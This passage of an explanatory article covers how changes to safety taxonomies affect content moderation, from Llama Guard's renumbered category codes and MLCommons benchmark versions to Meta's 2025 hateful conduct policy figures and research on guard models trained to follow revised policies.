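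An operator could try to keep the old numbers by putting version 2's list in the request, since Meta allows users to customise the categories. But Meta trained version 3 on the new list, so the operator would need to test whether the model followed the old one reliably. The next upgrade was safer because Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* dates to April 2025, kept version 3's numbering.

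### A constructed example of a dashboard and an alert

Suppose a company uses Llama Guard 2 to check the prompts sent to its chatbot. Each day the model flags 1,000 prompts, each with one code, and makes no mistakes. The company upgrades to Llama Guard 3 overnight but keeps the old labels on its dashboard. Users send the same mix of prompts the next day.

| Dashboard label | Code counted | Day before | Day after | What the code now means |
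|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | S6 | 80 | 0 | Specialized advice |
| Intellectual property | S7 | 150 | 80 | Privacy |
| Weapons | S8 | 10 | 150 | Intellectual property |
| Hate | S9 | 300 | 10 | Weapons |
| Self-harm | S10 | 60 | 300 | Hate |
| Sexual content | S11 | 400 | 60 | Self-harm |
| None | S12 | 0 | 400 | Sexual content |

Hate appears to have fallen by 97%, while requests about weapons appear to have risen fifteenfold. The company also has an alert that emails its hate speech team when S9 passes 450 in a day. If hateful prompts triple to 900, S9 stays at 10 and the team isn't alerted.

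Suppose the company also sends S8 prompts to its security staff and shows a crisis helpline to anyone whose prompt is labeled S10. After the upgrade, the security staff receive 150 prompts about copyright and none of the 10 about weapons. The helpline appears to 300 people who wrote something hateful, but not to the 60 who wrote about harming themselves.

The total number of unsafe prompts is 1,000 on both days, so a monitor that tracks only the total would miss the change. But the counts for individual codes jump, and an engineer who noticed that the jumps began with the upgrade could find the cause quickly. This would be harder on a service that flags only a few prompts a day, or where neighbouring categories have similar counts.

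### Reports of wrong codes

There appear to be no public reports of anyone making this mistake with Llama Guard. The closest are complaints about wrong codes that had other causes. In *Seems not working correctly?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jamie-de complained that a Llama Guard model classified requests for bomb instructions as safe and put other prompts in an "illogical" category. The user later found that they had applied the prompt template incorrectly. In another thread, *Given example code results in S1*, MarktHart reported that Llama Guard 2's example code wrongly returned S1, the code for violent crimes. The maintainers traced this to a bug in how the example built its prompt.

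The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the mistake is rare. Companies seldom publish errors in their internal moderation, and a company whose hate speech alerts stopped might assume its users were posting less hate speech. The two complaints also suggest that people who notice strange codes may look first for a fault in the prompt.

### Why a check for unknown codes misses reuse

OpenAI handled a similar change with less risk of confusion. In September 2024 it added two categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", to its moderation endpoint, which returns a result for each category by name. The existing categories kept their names, so a program that read only those names would still get the right results and would ignore the additions.

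Software can also make new categories visible. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a wrapper that runs Llama Guard 3 and converts its replies into a standard format. The wrapper attaches a description to each category code it knows. It keeps any unknown code but leaves the description blank, so that someone can notice that the list has grown.

This kind of check would catch only part of Meta's renumbering. Let K be the set of codes a program knows and R the set of codes the model can return. The check can detect only codes that are in R but not in K:

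$$R \setminus K = \{S1, \dots, S14\} \setminus \{S1, \dots, S11\} = \{S12, S13, S14\}$$

S9 is in both sets, so a program with version 2's table would still describe it as hate. In the constructed example, the 400 prompts with the unknown code S12 would give the company a good clue on the first day, but only because the new list is longer. If Meta had added only defamation and removed sexual content, both versions would have used S1 to S11 and the check would not have detected the change.

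The opposite check looks for categories that have disappeared. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, used to translate guard models' categories into OpenAI's names and raise an error if any required name was missing. Llama Stack removed both the translation and the error check in a code change labelled *chore*, which was copied to a mirror site by August 2025, and accepted that the results would no longer be compatible with OpenAI's format. This kind of check can catch a retired category but not a reused code such as S9, because the code is still present.

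To detect a reused code, software needs some information about what the code means, such as a stored version number or a test prompt with a known category. Replacing codes with names also helps, since a developer is unlikely to reuse a name like "weapons" for a copyright category.

Cloudflare replaced the numbered codes with names in its firewall for AI applications, a separate product from its filter. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* still listed S1 to S14. An early version of *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* included an example rule matching prompts coded "S2" or "S10". By October 2026, Cloudflare had rewritten the rule to match "NON_VIOLENT_CRIME" or "HATE_AND_DISCRIMINATION".

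The change from codes to names can also break old rules. If the firewall returns only the new names, a rule that looks for "S10" will never match, and the hateful prompts it was meant to block will get through. Cloudflare may have converted existing rules or continued to accept the old codes, but the page doesn't mention either. A rule that stops matching is easier to notice than one that starts matching the wrong category.

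The new list also has only six categories. Violence and weapons now share one, and defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections have no obvious replacement. The hate category now includes content that promotes dishonesty, manipulation or professional misconduct, so a customer who simply replaced "S10" with "HATE_AND_DISCRIMINATION" could start blocking messages unrelated to hate.

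### How the MLCommons hazard list changed

MLCommons uses its hazard list to test AI systems. Its benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then grades the chatbot on how often it gives them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

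| | Version 0.5 (2024) | Version 1.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the list | 13 | 12 |
| Hazards tested | 7 | 12 |
| Elections | A separate hazard, not tested | Part of specialized advice |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 12,000 official and 12,000 for practice, written by three suppliers |
| Simulated users | Typical, malicious and vulnerable adults | Malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom know a little about AI safety measures |

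The list became shorter because elections became part of the specialized advice category, which already covered financial, medical and legal matters. The rule for judging an answer about elections also differs from the one in Llama Guard 3.

Llama Guard 3's elections category covers incorrect information about how elections work, such as the wrong voting date. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, the test is instead whether the answer includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to verify the information. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to ignore whether the advice is true.

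| Answer about when to vote | Llama Guard 3, elections | Benchmark v1.0, specialized advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct date, no disclaimer | Acceptable | Violation |
| Wrong date, with a disclaimer | Violation | Acceptable |

A chatbot could therefore improve on one measure by doing worse on the other. Vidgen and colleagues also describe the hazard as election misinformation, though they had not yet written tests for it.

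Other category boundaries also moved. Version 0.5 included dangerous challenges and hoaxes under suicide and self-harm, but Vidgen and colleagues announced that version 1.0 would treat unintentional harm as specialized advice. Under the 2025 definitions, an answer that calls a dangerous activity categorically safe is a specialized advice violation. Version 0.5 also included threats of physical violence against protected groups under hate. Version 1.0 lists hate-motivated violent crimes under violent crimes and defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people.

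These moves affect the grade for a single hazard, presumably by changing which prompts count toward it. Each prompt in version 1.0 already has a hazard category, and annotators decide only whether an answer violates any of the rules, not which one. A chatbot's grade for hate therefore presumably depends on how often it gives any unacceptable answer to the prompts MLCommons files under hate.

### Comparing safety grades across versions

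An overall score can change simply because the benchmark covers more hazards. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts in each of the seven hazards that version 0.5 tested, and to 10% in each of five others. These figures are invented. With equal numbers of prompts for each hazard, its overall violation rate is 2% on the first seven and

$$\frac{7 \times 2\% + 5 \times 10\%}{12} \approx 5.3\%$$

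on all twelve. The chatbot appears more than twice as unsafe, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Merging hazards also changes their weight. Version 1.0 has 1,000 official prompts for each hazard. If elections had remained a separate hazard with 1,000 prompts, it would have made up one thirteenth of the test, or 7.7%. As one of four topics within specialized advice, it would make up about 2.1% if MLCommons divided that hazard's prompts evenly, so a chatbot that handles elections badly would lose less in an overall average.

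Comparing only the seven hazards that both versions tested would remove the effect of the added hazards, but not the effects of new prompts, new simulated users and changed definitions. Coding the same chatbot answers under both sets of definitions could measure the effect of the definitions alone. Measuring the whole difference between versions would require running the same chatbots through both benchmarks.

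The published results from version 0.5 are of little use for comparison because Vidgen and colleagues withheld the names of the tested models and warned against using this version to assess a system's safety.

Even two results from version 1.0 may cover different hazards. Ghosh and colleagues allow organisations to leave out sexual content or specialized advice where the category isn't relevant, for example if a service is meant to produce sexual content. MLCommons can also replace official prompts with reserve prompts to prevent developers from tuning their models to the test. Results are therefore easiest to compare when they are published with a list of the hazards covered and the name of the prompt set.

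### Folding 12 hazards into seven

In August 2026, version 1.0 was still the basis for a new safety classifier from the Brazilian company Quickium. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves et al., 2026) describes a method for training a model small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The researchers had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then trained smaller models to reproduce its answers. They reduced the 12 hazards to seven categories, partly because public data contained too few examples of some hazards.

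| Classifier's category | MLCommons hazards it covers |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; also confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialized advice; also other harmful advice |
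| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |

To compare the classifier with the benchmark, the team expands each category back into all the hazards it covers. They call this "lossy but consistent". It is lossy because the classifier's answer doesn't show which of those hazards applies, and consistent because a category always expands into the same ones.

Suppose a test contains 100 prompts that violate privacy and 50 that violate intellectual property, and the classifier correctly puts all 150 under sensitive information. Expanding that label into both categories marks every prompt as both a privacy violation and an intellectual property violation. Only 67% of the privacy labels and 33% of the intellectual property labels are then correct, even though the classifier made no mistakes in its own category system.

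The loss also limits what an operator can do with the results. Version 1.0 lets a service for adults turn off the sexual content hazard while keeping child sexual exploitation, but the classifier has one category for both. The team specifies that child sexual abuse material should always be flagged at maximum severity, which might help separate the two. But the classifier outputs only a category code and a score, and other sexual content could also score high.

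Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left elections out of the seven categories because they considered that part of the standard unstable. They treat elections as a thirteenth hazard, S13, outside the 12, but version 1.0 includes elections among the 12, under specialized advice. The mix-up probably came from Llama Guard 3, which supplied the training labels and lists elections as S13. The team's numbers for the other 12 hazards also match Llama Guard 3's codes, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' table lists the hazards in a different order and without codes.

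## Meta's 2025 rewrite of its hateful conduct policy and its enforcement figures

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, narrowed its definition of hateful content and announced it would rely more on users to report it. By the third quarter of that year, the number of hateful items it acted on had fallen by about 75%. Because Meta made both changes at once, its published figures don't show how much of the fall came from each.

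### What the policy newly allows

The change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* contains the old and new wording. Meta renamed the category from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct", but the revision mainly changed what the category covers.

| Statement | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| That a protected group doesn't exist | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| "I hate" or "I don't like" a protected group | Prohibited | No longer listed |
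| That males are superior to females | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| Calling a transgender person "it" | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| That gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Prohibited | Expressly allowed |
| That women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Prohibited | Expressly allowed |
| That all immigrants are criminals | Prohibited | No longer covered |
| Holocaust denial, slurs, comparing people to insects | Prohibited | Prohibited |

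The change for immigrants is easy to miss because the new policy still mentions "basic criminality". The policy has two tiers, and only the first, which covers the most severe attacks, protects immigrants. Meta moved accusations of ordinary crime from the first tier to the second. Calling a religious group criminals therefore still violates the policy, but calling immigrants criminals does not. Calling immigrants murderers or terrorists remains a first-tier attack.

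Meta's internal documents support this reading. *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry* (Maguire, 2026) reports that they list "immigrants are criminals" and "trans people don't exist" among the statements Meta allows. Meta says it distinguishes offensive speech from content likely to cause harm offline. A few of the policy edits made the rules more explicit instead of looser. For example, the ban on calls for political exclusion now mentions arguing for a group's incarceration.

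### How enforcement changed

Meta used to search for most kinds of violation with automated systems. It now searches mainly for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, and waits for a user report before acting on most others. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes added extra layers of review.

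Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in advance that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts by accident, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*.

### The figures before and after

Meta counts "content actioned", the number of items it acted on under each policy. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), Meta acted on 3.4 million Facebook items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. The other figures in this table come from The Australian Jewish News' *Social media platforms on the stand*.

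| Items acted on for hateful conduct | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.8 million | 3.4 million | 1.2 million | −79% |
| Instagram | 7.4 million | Not given | 2.0 million | −73% |

Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, Facebook's spam removals also fell, from 730 million to 366 million, and its fake account removals fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. A new definition of hateful conduct can't explain those declines, but they are a weak comparison because the volume of spam depends heavily on what spammers are doing.

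Meta also publishes the share of violating content that it finds before anyone reports it. For hate speech, this share rose from 23.6% when Meta first published it to over 97% by 2021, according to Facebook (2021). In its summary for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said the share fell across a range of policy areas but gave no figure for hateful conduct.

Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to violating content. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content increased more:

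| Quarter | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the latest from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The 2026 level is about three times that of late 2024, but views of violent content did not necessarily triple, because the new training affected how reviewers label the samples Meta uses to measure prevalence (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) likewise attributes an apparent rise in nudity on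 Instagram that quarter entirely to better measurement. It also reports a further rise in violent content on Facebook, which it attributes to the changes to reduce mistakes.

Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Shepparton News reports that Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, put the figure at roughly 0.02%.

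### Where the 79% figure comes from

In 2026 GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* applied the 79% drop to Facebook, Instagram and Threads together and did not give the dates being compared. The figure comes from a 6 July 2026 hearing of Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, where a lawyer for the inquiry put it to Good. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* says Good was shown two graphs. They probably came from an exhibit called "Transparency Report graphs", listed in the commission's *Hearing Day 6* (2026).

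The 79% drop is calculated correctly, but it applies only to Facebook. For Facebook and Instagram combined, the count fell 76%, from 13.2 million to 3.2 million. Those totals cover all hateful conduct, so they don't show what happened to antisemitic or anti-LGBTQ+ posts.

The baseline is a single quarter, which could have been unusually high. But if 3.4 million was the lowest count since 2018, every quarter in between was higher, and the fall to 1.2 million would be at least 65% measured from any of them.

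Good agreed that the figure was about right but said he didn't know the cause and did not want to speculate. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta had already attributed the decline across several policy areas partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

The new definition applied for 84 of the 90 days in the first quarter, so any immediate effect should have appeared almost fully in that quarter's count. Facebook's count fell by 2.4 million in that quarter and by another 2.2 million by the third quarter. The later decline looks more like a gradual change in enforcement or in what people posted.

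Another possible explanation is that Meta was slow to apply the new rules, as it has been with a revised policy before. The Australian Jewish News describes an Instagram post denying the Holocaust that went up a month before Meta banned such posts in 2020. It stayed up for more than three years, despite six user reports and checks by two human reviewers.

### How different causes can produce the same figures

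A removal count can fall because the definition narrows, enforcement loosens or people post less, and it can rise because enforcement improves. The number of hateful posts that Instagram acted on rose from 808,000 to 3.3 million in one quarter of 2020, and the company mostly credited better automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*.

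Prevalence is meant to avoid this problem because it measures how much violating content people see instead of how much the company removes. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison works only if the definition of violating content stays the same.

A hypothetical platform gets 10 million views a day. Its users write 1,000 posts a day that violate its policy, 600 mild and 400 severe. The platform removes all the mild posts and half of the severe ones before anyone sees them. The 200 severe posts it misses get 10 views each, so prevalence is 2,000 out of 10 million views, or 0.02%.

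Now suppose the platform stops removing the mild posts. It might now allow them, it might still prohibit them but no longer look for them, or users might have stopped writing them. The table shows what the platform would publish in each case, depending on whether any mild posts left up get 10 views each or almost none.

| What changed | Posts removed | Prevalence if mild posts get 10 views each | Prevalence if mild posts get almost no views |
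|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Only the definition | 200 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Only enforcement | 200 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Only what users post | 200 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In the last column, all three changes produce the same published series. This could happen if the platform's ranking system showed the mild posts to hardly anyone. When people do see those posts, readers of the report can detect looser enforcement from prevalence, but they can't tell a narrower definition from a change in what people write.

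Meta changed both its definition of hateful conduct and its enforcement, which makes a steady prevalence figure harder to interpret. Suppose hateful conduct made up 0.02% of views under the old policy, and half of those views were of content the new policy allows. If what people saw had not changed, prevalence would have fallen to 0.01%. If Meta still measured 0.02%, views of content it still prohibits would have doubled. Meta's statement that prevalence did not increase could therefore be true even if people saw more prohibited content.

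### Which published metrics could separate the causes

The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, content actioned, the share found proactively, appeals and restored content. The last four describe content that Meta acted on. The imaginary platform removes the same 200 posts whether the definition or the enforcement changes, so these four metrics would be nearly identical in both cases.

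A falling proactive share suggests weaker automated detection but doesn't prove it. The share would also fall if automated systems had found most of the mild posts, users had reported most of the severe ones, and the new policy then allowed the mild posts.

Counts for each rule would be more useful than Meta's published figures, which combine all the rules. Meta continued to prohibit Holocaust denial, so a large fall in removals under that rule would point to enforcement or to users' behaviour. A much larger fall under the rules that Meta loosened would suggest that the change in definition also contributed. This is the same idea as comparing an interrupted time series with one that the policy change could not have affected. Good also told the inquiry that Meta does not publish figures by target group and that, to his knowledge, it had not built a system to track them.

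### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

Meta's main defence of the changes is that it had been removing too much legitimate content. It estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Good said that after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta's systems had removed posts in which Jewish users spoke out against antisemitism. He also cited a photograph of a Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express praise or condemnation.

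Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025 and cut them by more than 75% by the second. Engadget notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. If Meta counted the total number of mistakes, that number would halve whenever removals halved, even if each decision was no more accurate.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a better measure, the percentage of content Meta acted on that actually violated its policies. Reviewers estimate this from samples of that content.

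| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Meta's overall estimate) | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| July–September 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

This suggests a real improvement, though the early estimate was rough and may not have covered the same kinds of content. The narrower definition could have either lowered or raised precision. If Meta had kept removing exactly the same posts, some removals would have become mistakes under the new rules, and precision would have fallen. But if the newly allowed statements had been hard to judge, no longer policing them could have raised precision.

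The precision figures are of almost no use for judging enforcement against hateful conduct in particular. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta reported over 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. If those were fewer than 10% of removals, Meta must have removed more than 365 million items. The 1.2 million removals for hateful conduct would be about a third of 1% of that total. Even if all of them were mistakes, overall precision would hardly change.

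Fewer mistakes also can't explain most of the fall in hateful conduct removals. If 20% of the 5.8 million items removed in late 2024 had been mistakes, eliminating them all would have reduced the count by about 1.2 million, but it fell by 4.6 million. The other 3.4 million must reflect newly allowed posts, violations that Meta no longer caught, or a decline in posting. This estimate assumes that mistakes were no more common for hateful conduct than for other removals, which may be wrong.

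### What critics found

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that content moderation reforms can promote free expression while protecting marginalised users. It objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, particularly for anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the new rules are good, which enforcement statistics can't show.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did its own count of comments aimed at American lawmakers. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, while bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. These counts are a useful check because they don't depend on Meta's definition. But comments to politicians are a small and unusual part of what people post. Political anger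 may also have grown over the same period, so Meta's change may not explain the whole rise.

Researchers from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram by reporting hateful and extremist content, and the platform left up 93% of it, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is a serious problem for a system that relies on reports, though the rate depends partly on the testers' definition of hateful. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, told the Australian inquiry that Meta removed 76.6% of the content it reported that clearly violated Meta's policies, and 57.3% of all the antisemitic content it reported.

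The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not published any assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether reducing automated detection would do more harm in some countries, especially those in conflict, than in others, and to report on its progress every six months.

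Meta replied in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a page it updated in June 2025. It said it had assessed the risks before January and considered how user reports and other policies could reduce them. It agreed only to examine whether the reporting was feasible. It also expected to keep an existing rule that allows severe attacks on a group unless they clearly refer to more than half of its members, arguing that reversing the rule would restrict legitimate speech.

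### What a dual-labelled sample would have shown

Meta could have measured the effect of the definition directly by dual coding a sample of posts from late 2024. For the 5.8 million Facebook items, the important number is the share that would still have been violations under the new policy. Two invented results show how much it matters:

| Share still violating | Expected count under the new definition | Fall due to the definition | Remaining fall to 1.2 million |
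|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.5 million | 0.3 million | 4.3 million |
| 60% | 3.5 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |

The new definition would hardly matter in the first case but would explain half the fall in the second. Dual labelling alone could not show how much of the rest came from looser enforcement and how much from fewer violating posts. To work that out, Meta would also need to estimate how many violating posts people wrote in each period, including the ones it missed.

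A second sample, drawn from everything people viewed, would correct the prevalence series. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest takes such a sample every day. At a prevalence of 0.02%, a simple random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 20 violations. Pinterest therefore samples risky and widely viewed posts more often, then reweights the results to represent all views.

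A language model labels Pinterest's sample according to a written policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review alone. Pinterest normally uses the policy in force that day, but it can relabel the same posts when a result looks suspicious. Having the model label the same posts under both the old and new policies would produce a dual-labelled sample. But the labels would have to be very accurate. If the true prevalence were 0.02% and the model wrongly flagged another 0.02% of views, half of the apparent violations would be false.

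Outsiders could have done part of this work. The change log shows both versions of the policy, and Meta says in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it has expanded researchers' access to its Content Library, a tool for studying what people post. Researchers could take posts that are still up, label them under both policies, and estimate how many the old one would have prohibited.

They could not do the same for the 5.8 million items without Meta's help, because they would need the posts that Meta had removed. They would also need its internal viewing records to sample views. Meta has been cautious about sharing such data even with invited reviewers. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) describes a panel that received confidential details of how the company samples and labels violations, but no access to user data.

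## Moderation models that must follow a revised policy

Meta's removal counts mixed the effect of new rules with changes in enforcement and in what people posted. An experiment can avoid this by keeping the posts the same and changing only the rules. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Case as Judge* with 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network that employs them.

The posts concern conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators rated each one safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. Content safety experts then wrote exemptions for non-hostile emotion (such as regret over a missed relationship), constructive views, legal or safety education, and factual discussion of one individual. Moving exempt posts to a lower risk level changed 10,000 labels, one in five.

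The experts devised this boundary change for the experiment, and it only relaxes the rules. The results therefore don't show how any method would perform under a new ban or an added category.

### Deciding by precedent

The team's own method, CaseLaw, compares each new post with posts that moderators have already decided:

1. A model called NoteCap reads the post, including any text in images and speech in videos. It writes a structured summary with the main claim, the topic, the style of expression and about six to eight suspicious passages in their original words.
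2. A second model turns the summary into a vector, so that posts with similar summaries get similar vectors.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of the 16 votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. Cases with only implicit signs of risk have higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches.
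5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a human moderator decides.

Suppose nine cases qualify to vote on a post about a breakup. Five are mid-risk, three are low-risk and one is safe, so the post is rated mid-risk. After the revision, moderators decide that four of the five mid-risk cases are exempt and relabel them as safe. The same nine cases now give five votes for safe, three for low-risk and one for mid-risk, so the post passes.

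Neither model has to change, because neither outputs a risk level. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts annotated for their content, not for their risk under a particular policy. But NoteCap selects which passages look suspicious, so if a revised policy prohibited a quite different kind of content, NoteCap might leave out passages needed to apply it.

### Which methods adapted

The table shows precision and recall averaged across the four risk levels. Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. The calculation in the last column is explained below.

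| Method | Before the revision (precision / recall) | After the revision (precision / recall) | Expected if the method ignored the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | 43 |
| Llama Guard, with its categories mapped to risk levels | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 | 50 |
| General model with retrieved examples, old labels kept | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 54 |
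| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 63 |
| Class-RAG (a trained classifier that also sees retrieved examples) | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 65 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 68 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 or 12. A stale model would lose accuracy too, as in the headache example. If it was right on a share a of posts, a fifth of the labels change and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong labels, its new accuracy, counting old mistakes that happen to match a new label, is

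$$0.8a + 0.2 \times \frac{1-a}{3}$$

For a model that was 77% accurate, this gives 63%. The calculation treats average precision and recall as if they were accuracy and assumes that the changed posts were no harder than the rest. Two rows of the table suggest that it works well enough. In one, Llama Guard never received the new policy, and in the other, the team deliberately kept the old labels on the retrieved examples. The measured scores in both rows are within about half a point of the prediction.

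The fine-tuned model scored only about two points above the prediction for a stale model. Full adaptation would have returned it to about 77%, so it closed about a sixth of the gap. Lu and colleagues don't say they retrained it on the revised labels, and judging by the score, they probably didn't. Class-RAG's result is harder to explain because its library of examples can be edited too. Either nobody edited the library or the trained classifier gave the new labels little weight, and the paper doesn't say which.

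The results after the revision therefore mostly compare a method that received new labels with methods that probably didn't. They show that editing the library works, but not that it works better than retraining on the same labels. The scores before the revision give a fairer comparison because both methods had up-to-date labels then, and CaseLaw led by about seven points. A retrained model might well have returned to its old score and still trailed CaseLaw.

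### Who relabels the cases

The "training-free" approach still requires people to relabel cases. If the changed labels were spread evenly through the dataset, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed new ones. At one case a minute, a rate invented here for illustration, that would take about 130 hours. Lu and colleagues give no time or cost for the relabelling. They report that, for the original labels, reviewers re-examined a random 10% of each batch without seeing the first answers, and moderators redid the work if agreement was 95% or less.

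For a real revision, the team proposes searching the library for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few examples. Moderators would then check the results and correct the labels. This takes less work than reviewing everything, but the model would still use the old-policy labels of any cases the search misses. The team doesn't report how many it would miss. The thresholds may also need rechecking, because the team set them using posts labelled under the policy in force at the time.

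The library also has to be large and balanced. In the team's tests, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 64.0 with 1,000 cases to 83.8 with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the score fell to 69.3, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 77% to 51%. Imbalance would be a serious problem after a category is split or added, because a new category starts with no cases and can't win a vote until moderators have found some.

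### Models that read the policy

A moderation model can receive the written policy along with each post, so changing the policy means editing a document. Llama Guard does this to a limited extent, since its prompt contains a list of categories. But *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) classifies it as able only to exempt categories and as needing retraining for structural changes.

Giving a model the revised policy doesn't ensure that the model uses it. A model trained on thousands of violent images labelled unsafe under a policy that prohibits violence can classify them all correctly by learning that violence is unsafe, without using the policy. To prevent this, developers vary the policy during training so that the content alone no longer determines the correct label.

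One way to prepare a model for a revised policy is to vary the category list during training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with ProGuard, a guard model for text and images. They randomly reassigned the category codes from one training example to the next. A code might mean weapons in one example and copyright in another, so memorising the codes was useless. A model trained this way should cope better with a renumbering like Llama Guard's. The researchers also deleted categories at random, and when the right category was missing, the model had to recognise this and propose a name for it.

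Another way is to change the rules and relabel the content. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers broadened or narrowed existing rules, added exemptions, reworded rules and wrote new ones. The same content could then be labelled safe in one training example and unsafe in another.

Shieldstral, a small model built on one from the French company Mistral, reduces the policy to a yes-or-no question. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) paired the same text with different questions. For example, a message encouraging someone to burn down a house while people sleep gets "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A model that learned only to detect danger would answer "yes" to both.

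Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained an image model directly on such opposites. Each pair contains one image and two policies, one that blocks it and one that permits it. A medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture, for instance, while a family policy blocks all nudity. Let s be the model's score for the answer "block". The training penalty for a pair is

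$$\max\left(0,\; m - \left[s(\text{blocking policy}) - s(\text{permitting policy})\right]\right)$$

where m is the gap the developers want. With m set to 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 give a penalty of 0.8, because the model is treating the two policies almost alike. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches 1. Training with this penalty gave the larger of the team's two models an F1 of 76.9, compared with 59.2 when the researchers trained on the extra examples without it. More examples of different policies were evidently not enough without a direct comparison between them.

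### Tests that change the policy and keep the image

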